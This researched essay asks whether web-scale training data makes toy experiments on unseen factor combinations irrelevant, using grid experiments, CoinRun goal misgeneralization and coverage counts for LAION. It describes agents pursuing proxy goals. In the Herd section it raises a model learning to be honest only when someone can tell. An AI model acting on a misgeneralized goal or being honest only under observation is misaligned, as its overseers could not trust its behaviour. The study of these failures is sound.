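# Does web-scale training data make toy experiments on unseen factor combinations uninformative?

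## What is the argument that web-scale data makes toy results irrelevant?

Compositional generalization is a machine learning model's ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts. Researchers usually study it in small, controlled experiments, where they train a model on some combinations and test it on others they held back. Models often fail these tests, but researchers disagree about whether we can learn anything from these failures about large models trained on text and images from the web. The question matters for AI safety because such experiments provide some of the clearest evidence that a trained system can pursue a goal its designers did not intend.

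### A grid with missing cells

Take three colours and three shapes, and train a model to name both. The training pictures come from six of the nine possible cells:

| | Square | Circle | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | seen | seen | held out |
| Blue | held out | seen | seen |
| Green | seen | held out | seen |

Colour and shape are *factors*, which are properties of an input that can vary separately. Background is another factor, and for a language model, whether it is chatting or using a tool is also a factor. A *combination* is one value for each factor, such as a red square. *Coverage* is the share of relevant combinations that occur in the training data, here six out of nine. The model shows *compositional generalization* if it gets the red triangle right after training on other red shapes and other triangles, but never a red triangle. A test built this way is a toy factor-composition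 experiment.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, use these colours and shapes to define the problem (they call a factor a "concept"), then run experiments of the same 3-by-3 form on several image sets. Their models scored close to 100% on combinations from training. On held-out combinations, accuracy at recognizing coloured handwritten digits fell by around 78%, but in every image set, accuracy on at least one factor fell by only 3% to 17%.

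A model that can recognise red and recognise triangles may still fail on a red triangle, because nothing red in the table is a triangle. When naming a red object's shape, the model can use colour to rule out one of the three answers, and training never penalises this. If the training set is cut to three cells, with every red thing a square, every blue thing a circle and every green thing a triangle, the model can name every shape in it from colour alone. Colour is then a *shortcut*, a feature that predicts the right answer in training but not everywhere.

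### The coin at the end of the level

Shortcuts cause classifiers to mislabel inputs, and they can also cause agents to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) gave the first experimental demonstrations of this. The researchers used reinforcement learning, which adjusts a system's behaviour according to the reward it collects, to train an agent on the platform game CoinRun. The agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still ran capably to the end of the level and generally ignored the coin.

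This is a smaller version of the grid. The two factors are whether a spot in the level holds the coin and whether it is the end of the level. Training contained only two of the four cells, the end with a coin and other spots without one. Because the coin was always at the end, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward, and only the learner's inductive biases could favour one over the other. Langosco and colleagues call the outcome *goal misgeneralization*, in which the agent stays competent in the new situation but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

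A simple score can hide this. *CoinRun* (2023), a later replication, reports an agent that got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, only slightly more than the 55.50% for a baseline agent. Coins often lie on the way, so the trained agent could get them without seeking them out. It kept moving right, even when that took it past the coin.

Another of the original experiments tested colour against shape directly. The agent learned to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, so the training reward was consistent with pursuing either the colour or the shape. When the agent then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89% of the time.

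These results are old now, and they come from small networks that learned from the pixels of arcade-style games, without web data. The same work also contains the best evidence for setting it aside. When just 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent became far more likely to go for the coin, and more randomization helped further. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) found a similar improvement in a game with apples, monsters and protective shields. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always around, kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. An agent trained on 100-step episodes, which include stretches without monsters, behaved almost exactly like one trained on 200-step episodes, the length used in the test.

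*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the term "distinguishing" for levels, like those extra ones, where the intended goal and its stand-in require different behaviour. A few distinguishing levels are not always enough. Langosco and colleagues first fixed a piece of cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then let it appear in a growing region around that corner. The agent kept using the location as its guide until the region was quite large.

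### The argument and the people who make it

Now replace the video game with a large part of the public web. Somewhere in it there are red triangles, and stories about people who look for a coin in an unusual place. The reply to the toy experiments starts there and runs roughly as follows:

1. Web data contains nearly all the combinations of factors that matter in use.
2. Models behave well on combinations they have met in training.
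3. So failures on unseen combinations rarely arise in web-trained models, and toy experiments, which measure such failures, say little about those models or the goals they learn.

Evidence from computer vision supports the first premise well, at least for simple kinds of novelty. For years researchers tested image classifiers on ImageNet-C, a set of photographs degraded with noise, blur and similar corruptions. This was a fair test of novelty for models trained on ImageNet, a curated collection of about 1.3 million labelled pictures. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a far larger collection of web images with captions, and easily found pictures with the same kinds of corruption. They write that models trained on such data are "likely exposed to all realistic corruptions". Testing these models on blurred pictures would therefore not measure how they handle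 unfamiliar images.

The second premise draws on CLIP, a family of models trained on web images and captions to match each image with its text. Most ImageNet models lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on a re-collected version of the ImageNet test, but CLIP models lose about 6. Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, tested five possible causes of this difference: the size of the training set, its distribution, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the mathematical objective. The more varied training distribution explained nearly all of the gain. Size did not explain it, since earlier work had found that training on a random sample of the same data lowers a model's accuracy without changing its robustness relative to other models of that accuracy. The argument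 from web-scale data is therefore better read as an argument about the variety of the data, which tends to come with scale, than about its size.

The argument takes a looser form in discussions of AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. In Zack M. Davis's October 2023 dialogue *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, a character named Simplicia bases her optimism on "massive pretraining on data of how humans do things". Pretraining is the first, broad stage of training, usually on web text or captioned images. Simplicia thinks a system built from such a wide record of human conduct will behave in a recognizably human way. Her opponent answers that any clever system could predict what people do, and that this ability implies nothing about its aims.

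The strongest version of the argument allows that some combinations are missing from the web. It requires only that these be rare, when weighted by how often they come up and how much is at stake, and that the data contain enough exceptions to any tempting shortcut to make relying on it a poor strategy. CoinRun gives some support for the second requirement, because separating the coin from the end of the level in one level in fifty made a large difference to what the agent pursued. One picture in fifty from LAION-400M would be eight million pictures. Anyone who expects a web-trained model to confuse the coin with the end of the level has to explain why that many exceptions would not prevent it.

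One answer is that a combination can occur in the training data without any training signal about the right behaviour on it. Shah and colleagues prompted Gopher, an earlier-generation language model with 280 billion parameters, with ten example dialogues in which the model had to ask the user for the values of exactly two unknown variables before evaluating an expression. When it was then given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked "What's 6?" before answering. Plain sums are surely common in web text, but Gopher's broad training data did not stop it from picking up from the ten examples that it should ask a question before evaluating an expression. Post-training, which is later and narrower, may have a similarly strong effect on a model's goals. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that when OpenAI added documents about well- or badly-behaved AI between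 pretraining and post-training, further reinforcement learning outweighed their effect in situations unlike the documents.

### Three claims that need different evidence

The claim that web-scale data makes toy experiments irrelevant can mean three things: that no combination is new to the model, that new combinations do occur but large models can handle them, or that toy training differs too much from real training for a useful comparison. Writers can switch between these claims within a single paragraph, and evidence for one often has no bearing on the others.

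**Nothing is new to the model.** Researchers can check this claim without running a model, by listing the combinations that matter for some use, searching the training set for them, and reporting the share they find. The hard part is deciding what counts as a match. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) shows how much the result depends on that decision. Earlier work had removed near-copies of the test pictures from CLIP's training data and found that the model still did well on sketches, paintings and other "renditions" of objects. The remaining data still contained many other sketches and paintings, even though the result looked like generalization. By a strict count, renditions made up at least 7.9% of a de-duplicated LAION set, or about 16 million images, compared with at least 0.4% of ImageNet.

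**New combinations occur, but large models handle them.** Testing this claim requires scoring a model on combinations known to be missing from its training data, because a model can do well on an ordinary test either by working out the answer or by having seen it in training. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore trained CLIP only on natural images, 57 million of them. Its performance on renditions dropped markedly, and they concluded that web data had created an illusion of generalization. Li and colleagues instead invented six distortions strange enough to be rare even on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph out of small tiles that are themselves other pictures. Most models did much worse on these than on the older corruptions in ImageNet-C, yet the best models matched or beat the best human observers. This result supports the claim, although their measurements show only that the distortions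 are further from the web data than ImageNet-C is, not that they are absent from it.

The most confident statement of this claim comes from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and concerns language. In *Dario Amodei*, an interview of February 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him why developers build so many practice environments for particular skills if their models can learn on the fly. Amodei replied that the aim is not to show a model every way that words could be put together. He recalled that GPT-1, trained on a narrow body of literary text, generalized poorly, and that models began to generalize with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad scrape of the internet. GPT-2 could continue the pattern in a list of house sizes and prices, in effect a rough linear regression, without having seen that exact thing before. He expects reinforcement learning to generalize in the same way as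 its tasks become more varied. His example concerns ability, however, whereas the CoinRun agent was capable enough but had not learned the intended goal.

This claim and the previous one are in tension. The more complete the web's coverage is, the fewer chances anyone has to see a model handle something new, and the less evidence its good record provides about how it would do so.

**Toy training is too different from web-scale training to compare.** We can test this argument by making the same change to the training data of a small model and a large pretrained one, then checking whether the small model's response predicts the large one's. Counting combinations does not test it, and experiments that only observe a large model give weaker evidence. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) placed a language-model agent in small grid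 worlds. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key and reached its target every time. When the door was removed, the key was useless but still systematically influenced the agent's behaviour. Langosco and colleagues had earlier found that agents trained where keys were scarce kept gathering them when there were more than enough. The similarity is suggestive, but the 2026 experiment did not vary the language model's training data, so the cause may be quite different. Perhaps the model learned from written puzzles, in which keys nearly always have a use.

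Anyone who dismisses toy experiments as too remote has to apply the same standard to the toy results they like. In *Alignment Implications of LLM Successes*, Simplicia cites a tiny network that learned addition modulo 59 (clock arithmetic with 59 hours) from 80% of the possible problems and then solved the rest. She argues that frontier systems are the same technology scaled up. Her example is itself a test of unseen factor combinations, on a 59-by-59 grid with a fifth of the cells missing. If its success carries over to large models, a failure on a sparser grid can't be dismissed just because the experiment was small. The consistent position is that both results may carry over, each at a similar level of coverage, so much depends on what fraction of the possible combinations web data covers.

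### How far out, and in which direction

Seth Herd, who worked for about two decades in a lab that built neural network models of the brain, argues in *Broadening the training set for alignment* (January 2026) that generalization depends on how far outside the training distribution a case lies, and along which dimension. He considers it too coarse to treat a situation as either inside or outside the training data, as much of this debate does.

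Herd compares training data to an island, using the example of a network that learns to recognize forks. A familiar fork seen from a held-out angle is on dry land. A new fork of a similar design, seen from familiar angles, is near the island's edge, which is roughly where Herd places most current evaluations. If training covered forks with three and five tines, a four-tined fork is in a lake, with training data on most sides but no close neighbour on the dimension that matters. If training covered three to five tines, a six-tined fork is in a bay, because it is ordinary in material, shape and lighting and falls outside the data only in its number of tines. A two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a transparent table is far out to sea, and Herd places a model trained as a chatbot and then left to run the world about as far out.

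The red triangle held out of the opening grid is a gap surrounded by training data, with red squares and red circles on one side and blue and green triangles on the other. Toy factor-composition experiments test only gaps of this kind, because every part of a held-out combination has to appear somewhere in training. Failures in these gaps are more surprising than failures outside the range of the training data, and easier to repair, because one can add the missing combination to the training set. The argument from web data is also most believable for these gaps. A huge and varied dataset plausibly fills many of them and extends the range the data covers. It offers much less assurance about a decision that no person or machine has yet faced.

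Herd proposes broadening training by adding the kinds of high-stakes decision that cause worry and varying the surrounding details that should make no difference. A reader replied that he knew of no good way to define the dimensions for a language model, whose inputs are long strings of words with no natural ordering, or to identify the relevant ones. Herd conceded that nobody knows, but thought the dimensions include quite abstract ones, such as honesty. A network may well have learned to represent both honesty and honesty when someone can tell. If honest answers are rewarded only where someone can tell, the reward fits both equally well.

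## What do toy experiments predict when training data becomes more varied?

Putting the coin in an unusual place in a few training levels was enough to change what the CoinRun agent pursued. In toy experiments, researchers can add such examples in measured steps and find out both when a model fails and when it stops failing.

Early studies mostly showed that models fail on new combinations of factors. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues, 2025) reviews the studies on images. Montero and colleagues (2021) found that models whose internal representations separated the factors more cleanly did not necessarily handle new combinations better. Schott and colleagues (2022) found that many design features meant to help networks generalize were not enough for new combinations. Later work varied the training data and measured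 how the failures changed.

### Filling in the grid

Uselis and colleagues controlled how much of the grid a model was trained on. Each of two factors takes n values, so the grid has n × n cells. Every value appears in k training combinations, so the training set covers n × k cells. The opening grid of colours and shapes has n = 3 and k = 2. The training cells form a diagonal band that wraps around at the edges, so every value is equally common.

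The researchers used coloured handwritten digits, simple 3D scenes, hearts of different sizes and orientations, animals against different backgrounds, and a new set of irregular polygons. Each factor had up to 6 values in the heart images and up to 60 in the animal images. They trained a ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, from scratch on these images to name both factors, while other properties such as position varied freely. They kept the version of the network that did best on the held-out combinations, which favours the model.

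With n = 3 and k = 2, the drops on unseen combinations ranged from 27% to 95% according to the overview of the results, although they were much smaller for the easiest factor in each dataset.

When Uselis and colleagues quadrupled the training set by adding more pictures of the same combinations, accuracy on unseen combinations was still 60 to 80 points lower than on seen ones. This test is limited because it used k = 1, where each colour comes with only one shape, so extra pictures cannot separate the two. A fairer test used photographs of real objects with k = 2, and extra images of the same combinations also brought no improvement.

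New combinations did help. As k rose, the network passed through roughly three phases:

| Share of combinations seen | What the network's features contain | Accuracy on unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 10% | Unreliable information about each factor | About chance |
| About 25% to 75% | Full information about each factor, in a tangled form | 60% to 80% |
| Above about 75% | Each factor's information in a separate, additive form | Above 90% on most datasets |

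The boundaries are approximate. The paper's main text doesn't assign the range from 10% to 25% to any phase, while its summary starts the middle phase at 10%. The polygons were an exception to the last row. Even when training included 13 of the 14 possible partners for each value, ResNet-50 reached only 80% on the remaining combinations.

In the middle phase, the network's features already contain the information needed for the right answer. A new classifier trained on those features, using examples from every cell, can identify both factors almost perfectly. The original classifier still fails on unseen cells because their features fall outside the regions it learned to associate with the correct labels.

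### Why two combinations per value can be enough

The additive form in the last phase is called *linear factorization*. A network turns each image into a vector, or list of numbers, before its final layer identifies the factors. If these vectors are linearly factored, the vector for a red triangle is the sum of one vector for red and one for triangle. Uselis and colleagues found that such sums explained more than 80% of the variation in the vectors in the last phase.

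Linear factorization makes unseen combinations predictable from seen ones. In the opening grid, the red triangle is held out, but training includes the red circle, the blue triangle and the blue circle. Adding the first two and subtracting the third gives:

(red + circle) + (blue + triangle) − (blue + circle) = red + triangle

Uselis and colleagues prove that this works for a grid of any size when each value appears in two training combinations. The argument has three steps:

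1. Two filled cells in the same row have the same colour, so subtracting one from the other leaves the difference between two shapes. Two filled cells in the same column likewise give the difference between two colours.
2. The diagonal band links all the filled cells into one chain. Following the chain gives the difference between any two shapes and between any two colours.
3. Starting from any filled cell and adding the right differences gives the vector for any empty cell. A linear classifier can then name the colour by ignoring every direction in which shapes differ, and name the shape by ignoring every direction in which colours differ.

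The last step requires that the colour directions and shape directions do not overlap. The researchers assume this, but note that the assumption can fail as the number of values grows, because there may not be enough dimensions.

The pattern of filled cells matters too. Suppose that two colours appear only with squares and circles, and two other colours appear only with triangles and stars. Every value has two partners, but no filled cell links the two blocks, so nothing in the training set fixes where a triangle in one of the first two colours should fall. Conversely, the full band contains one more cell than necessary. Its 2n cells form a closed loop, and any one of them follows from the others, so 2n − 1 are enough. (The published proof treats all 2n equations as independent, but this slip does not affect the result.)

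With 100 colours and 100 shapes, there are 10,000 combinations. In the ideal case, 200 of them (2%) are enough. If a network has to be trained on about 75% of the combinations before it reaches the last phase, it needs about 7,500.

These numbers differ so much because the proof assumes a linearly factored representation, even for images the network has never seen, and covers only how much data a classifier needs on top of it. In the experiments, the network must also learn the representation. When each colour appears with only two shapes, many representations fit the training data perfectly, and most of them are not additive. Each new combination rules out some of the non-additive ones, whereas another picture of an old combination rules out hardly any.

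Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, prove a result that limits which other structures could let a network succeed. They consider factors with two values each and a linear classifier trained in the standard way. The classifier must name every combination correctly and give the same probabilities whichever permitted training set it learned from. Under those conditions, the representation has to be linearly factored, with the directions for different factors at right angles. The second requirement is demanding, and the researchers describe it as an idealization, so real networks may succeed with a looser structure.

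For m factors of n values each, the same paper gives 1 + m(n − 1) well-chosen combinations as enough in the ideal case. With ten factors of ten values each, this is 91 combinations out of ten billion. A good representation could therefore work with extremely sparse data, and the difficulty is getting ordinary training to produce one.

### Swapping parts that behave alike

Adding vectors suits pictures whose properties don't depend on each other, but in many language tasks, each step uses the answer to the previous one. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025) studied how much variety in training data a model needs for these tasks in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*.

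Suppose a training set contains three facts:

- Ann's mother was born in Leeds.
- Bob's aunt was born in Leeds.
- Ann's mother works at a bank.

Suppose Ann's mother and Bob's aunt are the same person, whom the training set never names, and the model has to predict where Bob's aunt works. It can do this if it learns that "Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" lead to the same answer in the context they share, and treats them as interchangeable. Chang and colleagues call such fragments *functionally equivalent*.

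They then draw a *substitution graph*, in which every possible input is a point and a line joins two inputs that differ only by a swap of equivalent fragments. Here a line joins the question about Bob's aunt's job to the fact about Ann's mother's job. A learner that relies only on such swaps can answer a new question if a path connects that question to a training example. Otherwise, the learner has to guess.

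One shared birthplace is weak evidence that two fragments are equivalent, since two different women could both come from Leeds. Chang and colleagues therefore require two fragments to agree in at least k shared contexts before counting them as equivalent. An input is in the *k-coverage* of a training set if swaps of equivalent fragments connect it to a training example. "Coverage" here does not mean the share of combinations in the training data, and this k is not the one used for the colour-and-shape grid.

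The experiment used small language models trained from scratch on meaningless symbols. One random table turned the first two symbols of each input into a hidden middle symbol, and another turned the middle symbol and the third input symbol into the answer. Because the tables were random, the models had no other pattern to exploit. Each test input required two lookups that had both occurred in training, but never together. With 50 symbols, there were about 61,000 inputs whose two lookups both occurred in training, including the training inputs themselves.

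A training set of 5,000 examples was enough to connect every test input to a training example through swaps supported by one shared context, but the models needed more evidence than that. A model trained on 10,000 examples was more accurate on inputs supported by more shared contexts, and inputs with few of them lagged even after extensive training. On inputs outside the coverage, accuracy stayed at chance, one in fifty, however long the model trained. Accuracy on the test inputs abruptly became perfect at around 20,000 training examples, about a third of the possible ones.

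Chang and colleagues also prove that if a learner needs k shared contexts before it will make a swap, the number of examples it requires grows roughly as n raised to the power 2.5 − 0.5/k, where n is the number of symbols. The exponent is 2 when one context is enough and 2.25 when the learner needs two, and it stays below 2.5 however large k gets. They prove that a smaller exponent would not always be enough when k is at least 2.

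A rough count shows where this exponent comes from:

1. There are n² possible opening pairs and n possible middle symbols, so about n pairs lead to each middle symbol.
2. In a training set of N examples, each pair appears with about N/n² different third symbols. Two pairs therefore share about (N/n²)²/n contexts on average.
3. When this average is small, the chance of sharing at least k contexts is roughly the average raised to the power k.
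4. To connect all n pairs that lead to the same middle symbol, this chance has to be at least about 1/n, so that each pair has a partner it can swap with. Solving for N gives the exponent.

The measured exponent was 2.26, close to the prediction for a learner that needs two shared contexts. When the number of symbols doubles, the required data grows nearly fivefold, while the number of possible inputs grows eightfold. With a larger vocabulary, the learner therefore needs more examples but a smaller share of the possible inputs.

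### More factors and larger models

Both lines of work connect failure to a lack of variety in the training data. If this relationship is general, the toy experiments still apply to models trained on web data, and they predict success where the web is varied enough and failure where it is not. This inference depends on the relationship holding for more than two factors and for larger models.

Camposampiero and colleagues trained more than 5,000 image models in tests where three to six factors mattered. They kept the amount and variety of training data fixed, and varied how many factors each test image shared with the most similar training image. Accuracy usually fell as this number fell. On two of the six datasets, most models were almost perfect when every test image shared at least two factors with some training image, but struggled when some shared only one. Accuracy therefore depends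 on how much the unseen combinations differ from those in training, as well as on the share of combinations seen.

Models with a separate sub-network for each factor beat the best ordinary design by about 21% on average, so the amount of variety a model needs depends on its design as well as the data. However, giving every factor its own network takes a lot of resources and requires knowing the factors in advance.

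The most recent evidence comes from models that generate images. Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, trained diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise, to draw simple objects with requested properties. When they kept the total number of images fixed, showing more combinations raised accuracy on unseen ones, even though each combination then had fewer images. More images per combination gave no consistent gain. The table shows how often the models got one of the two requested properties right on unseen combinations:

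| Pair of factors | Property scored | About 25% of combinations seen | 50% seen | 75% seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position and rotation | Rotation | 6% | 74% | 100% |
| Position and shape | Shape | 13% | 55% | 100% |
| Size and shape | Size | 26% | 51% | 72% |
| Colour and count | Count | 38% | 38% | 97% |
| Position and size | Size | 46% | 96% | 100% |
| Shape and count | Shape | 13% | 14% | 10% |

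Most pairs of properties improve with more varied training data, but how much variety they need differs widely. Shape and count is the only pair where neither property improved. In most of the failed pictures for this pair, objects touch and merge together, so the problem may be drawing several separate objects rather than combining the two properties.

Sethi and colleagues also trained a model on size, position, shape and colour together. After seeing 75% of the combinations, it got every property right on the unseen ones. High coverage can therefore be enough for four factors, but they tested only one model at one level of coverage, so the result doesn't establish how much coverage is needed.

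Variety within the training range did not prepare these models for values outside it. When asked for a position beyond that range, the four-factor model missed the position every time and drew the right shape only 32% of the time, even though the shapes were familiar. Better performance on unseen combinations within the training range is therefore a poor guide to performance outside it.

Uselis and colleagues ran synthetic experiments with up to ten factors, but these do not test this relationship. They adjusted vectors directly for each combination, without a network that processes images, and found that mostly linear structure emerged under standard training objectives. Because they fitted the vectors to all the combinations, or to a sample of 100,000 when there were more than that, the experiments show which structure a good fit tends to have, but not how many missing combinations a network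 could handle.

The evidence on model size is mixed. Chang and colleagues found nearly the same exponent in models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and the exponent for a different architecture also fell within the predicted range. *COGITAO* (2025) reports no noticeable gain on unseen combinations in visual reasoning puzzles when models grew from 1 million to 25 million parameters. But Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, found that increasing data and model size alone produced compositional generalization.

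The results may be compatible, because the success reported in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* depends on a training distribution that sufficiently covers the space of tasks. A larger model may make better use of varied data but still need it. However, even 1.5 billion parameters is small by current standards, and none of these experiments rules out that much larger models behave differently.

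Modern language models can also write out intermediate steps, which changes how much data they need. When Chang and colleagues trained models to give the middle symbols before the answer, the exponent for a three-step task fell from 2.58 to 1.76. Writing out the steps turns one long chain into several short lookups that the model can learn separately.

For some tasks, even training on most of the possible inputs is not enough for efficient learning. Suppose the answer to a question about Bob's aunt depended both on who she was and on whether the question mentioned Bob or Ann. "Ann's mother" and "Bob's aunt" would then not be interchangeable, even though they refer to the same person. In symbol tasks with this structure, models failed to generalize fully after standard training on 50,000 of the 61,000 possible inputs. A model with 1.5 billion parameters did not do significantly better, and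 writing out the middle symbol, which corresponds to the aunt, helped only partly. Very long training eventually raised accuracy to 96%, but the model had not formed a single representation of each middle symbol.

Random symbol tables are harder than natural language in one respect, because the two tables have nothing in common. In natural language, a person who knows how to find someone's employer can use that knowledge at any point in a chain of questions. Chang and colleagues accept that models may use such regularities to generalize beyond what swaps allow. Their theorem describes what a model can do with swaps alone, so a model that fails on a random table won't necessarily fail on a natural task with the same number of steps.

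### Counting partners instead of cells

The estimate of 7,500 combinations for a grid of 100 colours and 100 shapes assumed that the 75% threshold holds at any grid size, which there is good reason to doubt. Uselis and colleagues increased the number of values while keeping the number of training partners per value fixed, so the network saw a smaller share of the grid. Accuracy on unseen combinations still improved on all four datasets they tested this way.

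Sethi and colleagues found something similar with combinations of four or eight shapes and eight or sixteen colours. Accuracy was near 40% when each shape appeared with two colours on average, between 59% and 100% with four colours, and 100% with six or more. Six colours are 75% of the available colours when there are eight, but 37.5% when there are sixteen.

If six partners were also enough with 100 colours and 100 shapes, training would need about 600 combinations, which is much closer to the ideal 200 than to 7,500. None of these studies tested a grid of that size this way, and harder pairs of factors would probably need more, but the falling share in the symbol tasks is consistent with this estimate. So a low percentage of filled cells in web data would not be enough to predict failure, because each value in a very large vocabulary could still have many partners.

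This helps the argument from web-scale data, but only for values that have many partners. Even if the average is high, some values may have almost none. *Revisiting the Compositional Generalization Abilities of Neural Sequence Models* (2022) tested this in a language task where models translate simple commands into sequences of actions. The models generalized well when some words had moderately more examples than others, but poorly when the distribution was so skewed that most words appeared in only one or very few combinations. Adding a word on its own or in a single example did not help the models use it elsewhere; the extra words had to appear in several different combinations.

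## How many combinations does web data leave out?

Web data is skewed too, and it is small compared with the number of combinations its vocabulary allows. In *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, Qu and Xie (2025) removed filler words such as "the" from the captions of LAION-400M, reduced the rest to their dictionary forms, and kept the 21,718 words that occurred more than 10,000 times. Those words can form about 236 million pairs, 1.7 trillion sets of three, and 9.3 quadrillion sets of four, while the dataset has 400 million captions.

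### Room for pairs but not for triples

Comparing 236 million pairs with 400 million captions understates how much the captions cover, because one caption contains many pairs. If every caption had ten different words from the list, for example, each would contain 45 pairs, 120 triples and 210 sets of four.

| Words combined | Possible combinations | Places in 400 million ten-word captions | Places per combination |
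|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 236 million | 18 billion | 76 |
| 3 | 1.7 trillion | 48 billion | 0.03 |
| 4 | 9.3 quadrillion | 84 billion | 0.000009 |

So the arithmetic doesn't prove that any pair is missing, but at least 97% of triples would be absent even if no triple occurred twice. More data helps only a little. A hundred times as many captions would have room for each triple nearly three times on average, but would still leave out more than 99.9% of the sets of four.

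The number of combinations multiplies in the same way as factors are added. If each factor has ten values, two factors have 100 combinations, three have 1,000, and nine have a billion. A billion is more than twice the number of pictures in LAION-400M, and each picture can show only one combination of all nine factors. Yet there are only 3,600 ways to choose two of the nine factors and give each a value, and a varied collection could easily include every one. Whether the web contains "nearly all combinations" therefore depends heavily on how many factors have to match at once.

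Captions also aren't spread evenly over the possible combinations. If words appeared independently, two words that each appear in 10,000 of the 400 million captions would appear together in 10,000 × 10,000 / 400 million = 0.25 captions on average. The next table repeats this calculation for more common words and larger datasets.

| Captions containing each word | Expected captions with two such words | With three | With four |
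|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.000006 | Almost zero |
| 100,000 | 25 | 0.006 | 0.000002 |
| 1,000,000 | 2,500 | 6 | 0.02 |

Two words from the bottom of Qu and Xie's list would have a 78% chance of never appearing in the same caption, although each has thousands of examples. Even four words that each appear in a million captions would rarely appear together.

In real text, some words tend to occur together. Qu and Xie measure this with *pointwise mutual information* (PMI), the logarithm of the ratio between how often two words occur together and how often they would if they were independent. High-PMI pairs take up places that other pairs would otherwise fill, so the real gaps are probably larger than the table suggests. Qu and Xie found pairs that never occur together, and they consider it prohibitively expensive to collect enough examples of every combination.

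### What researchers found when they looked

Uselis and colleagues made a grid of nouns and adjectives for LAION-400M, like the grids in their toy experiments. Most of the cells are empty. They give no percentage, but mention "tiny seat" and "melted apple" as plausible combinations that occur rarely or never. The grid records words, so the dataset may well include a picture of a tiny seat with a caption about doll's house furniture.

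A grid of all nouns and adjectives includes many nonsensical pairs, so a better test starts from things that people photograph. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) uses two standard collections of captioned photographs, Flickr-1K and COCO-5K, and a list of 945 nouns from their captions. Researchers use these collections to test retrieval, in which a model has to find the picture that matches a caption (text-to-image) or the caption that matches a picture (image-to-text).

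Wiedemer and colleagues counted a test caption or picture as a new combination if every object in it occurred somewhere in the model's training set but no single training example contained all of them. New combinations made up 17% to 44% of the captions and 89% to 98% of the pictures. The training sets ranged from 3 million to 400 million examples, and the share of new combinations was generally lower for larger sets. A set of 30 million computer-generated pictures, designed to cover diverse combinations, lacked more of the test combinations than the web datasets did.

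The two ranges are so far apart mainly because a picture contains more than its caption mentions. Someone who photographs a dog on a sofa will probably write "dog on a sofa", though the picture also shows a lamp, a rug, a window and a cup. If some training example has a dog and a sofa but none has all six objects, the picture is a new combination even though the caption isn't.

The counting method widens the difference. Wiedemer and colleagues counted an object as present in a training example only when the caption named it and RAM++, an automatic image tagger, also found it in the picture. Another photograph of the same living room would therefore count as a match only if its caption listed the lamp, the rug, the window and the cup.

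Suppose the method detects each object in a picture half the time, independently of the others. It then recognizes a pair of objects in 25% of the pictures that contain both, but a set of six in only 1.6% of the pictures that contain all six. If the training set had 100 pictures of a particular pair and 100 of a particular set of six, the method would almost certainly find the pair at least once, but it would have about a 20% chance of never finding the set of six and wrongly counting that combination as new.

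The tagger can also make the opposite error, such as tagging a cup that isn't there. This can make a missing combination seem present in the training set, or make an ordinary scene look new if the error is in a test picture.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, found no shared concept between picture and caption in about 5% of LAION-400M's examples and 36% of those in YFCC-15M, a smaller set built from Flickr photographs. Wiedemer and colleagues adapted the counting method developed in that paper.

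The range for captions, 17% to 44%, is therefore much more trustworthy than the range for pictures. It is still a large share for captions of ordinary photographs, which nobody selected for being unusual. But a query with five objects counts as new even if every group of four of them occurs together in training, and Wiedemer and colleagues leave such partial matches for later work. In the toy experiments of Camposampiero and colleagues, accuracy depended on how much a test image shared with its nearest training image, so queries with these partial matches should be among the easiest new ones to handle.

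### The long tail

Some things are very common on the web, and many others are rare. Zipf's law is an idealized version of this pattern, in which the second most common item occurs half as often as the first, the hundredth occurs one-hundredth as often, and so on. Udandarao and colleagues searched five image-text datasets for 4,029 concepts taken from 27 test sets. More than two-thirds of the concepts appeared with almost negligible frequency relative to the size of the datasets.

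Adding another web crawl provides few examples of rare concepts, because different crawls tend to lack the same ones. Across four of the datasets, the correlations between concept frequencies ranged from 0.63 to 0.97, although the developers had collected and cleaned the data very differently. The *Seed1.5-VL Technical Report* (2025) also found a long tail of visual concepts at larger scale, in the raw data for a model trained on billions of image-text pairs.

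How much has a dataset missed if nobody knows how long the tail is? The Good–Turing estimate, which goes back to a 1953 paper by I. J. Good, gives a surprisingly simple answer:

chance that the next item is new ≈ number of items seen exactly once / size of the sample

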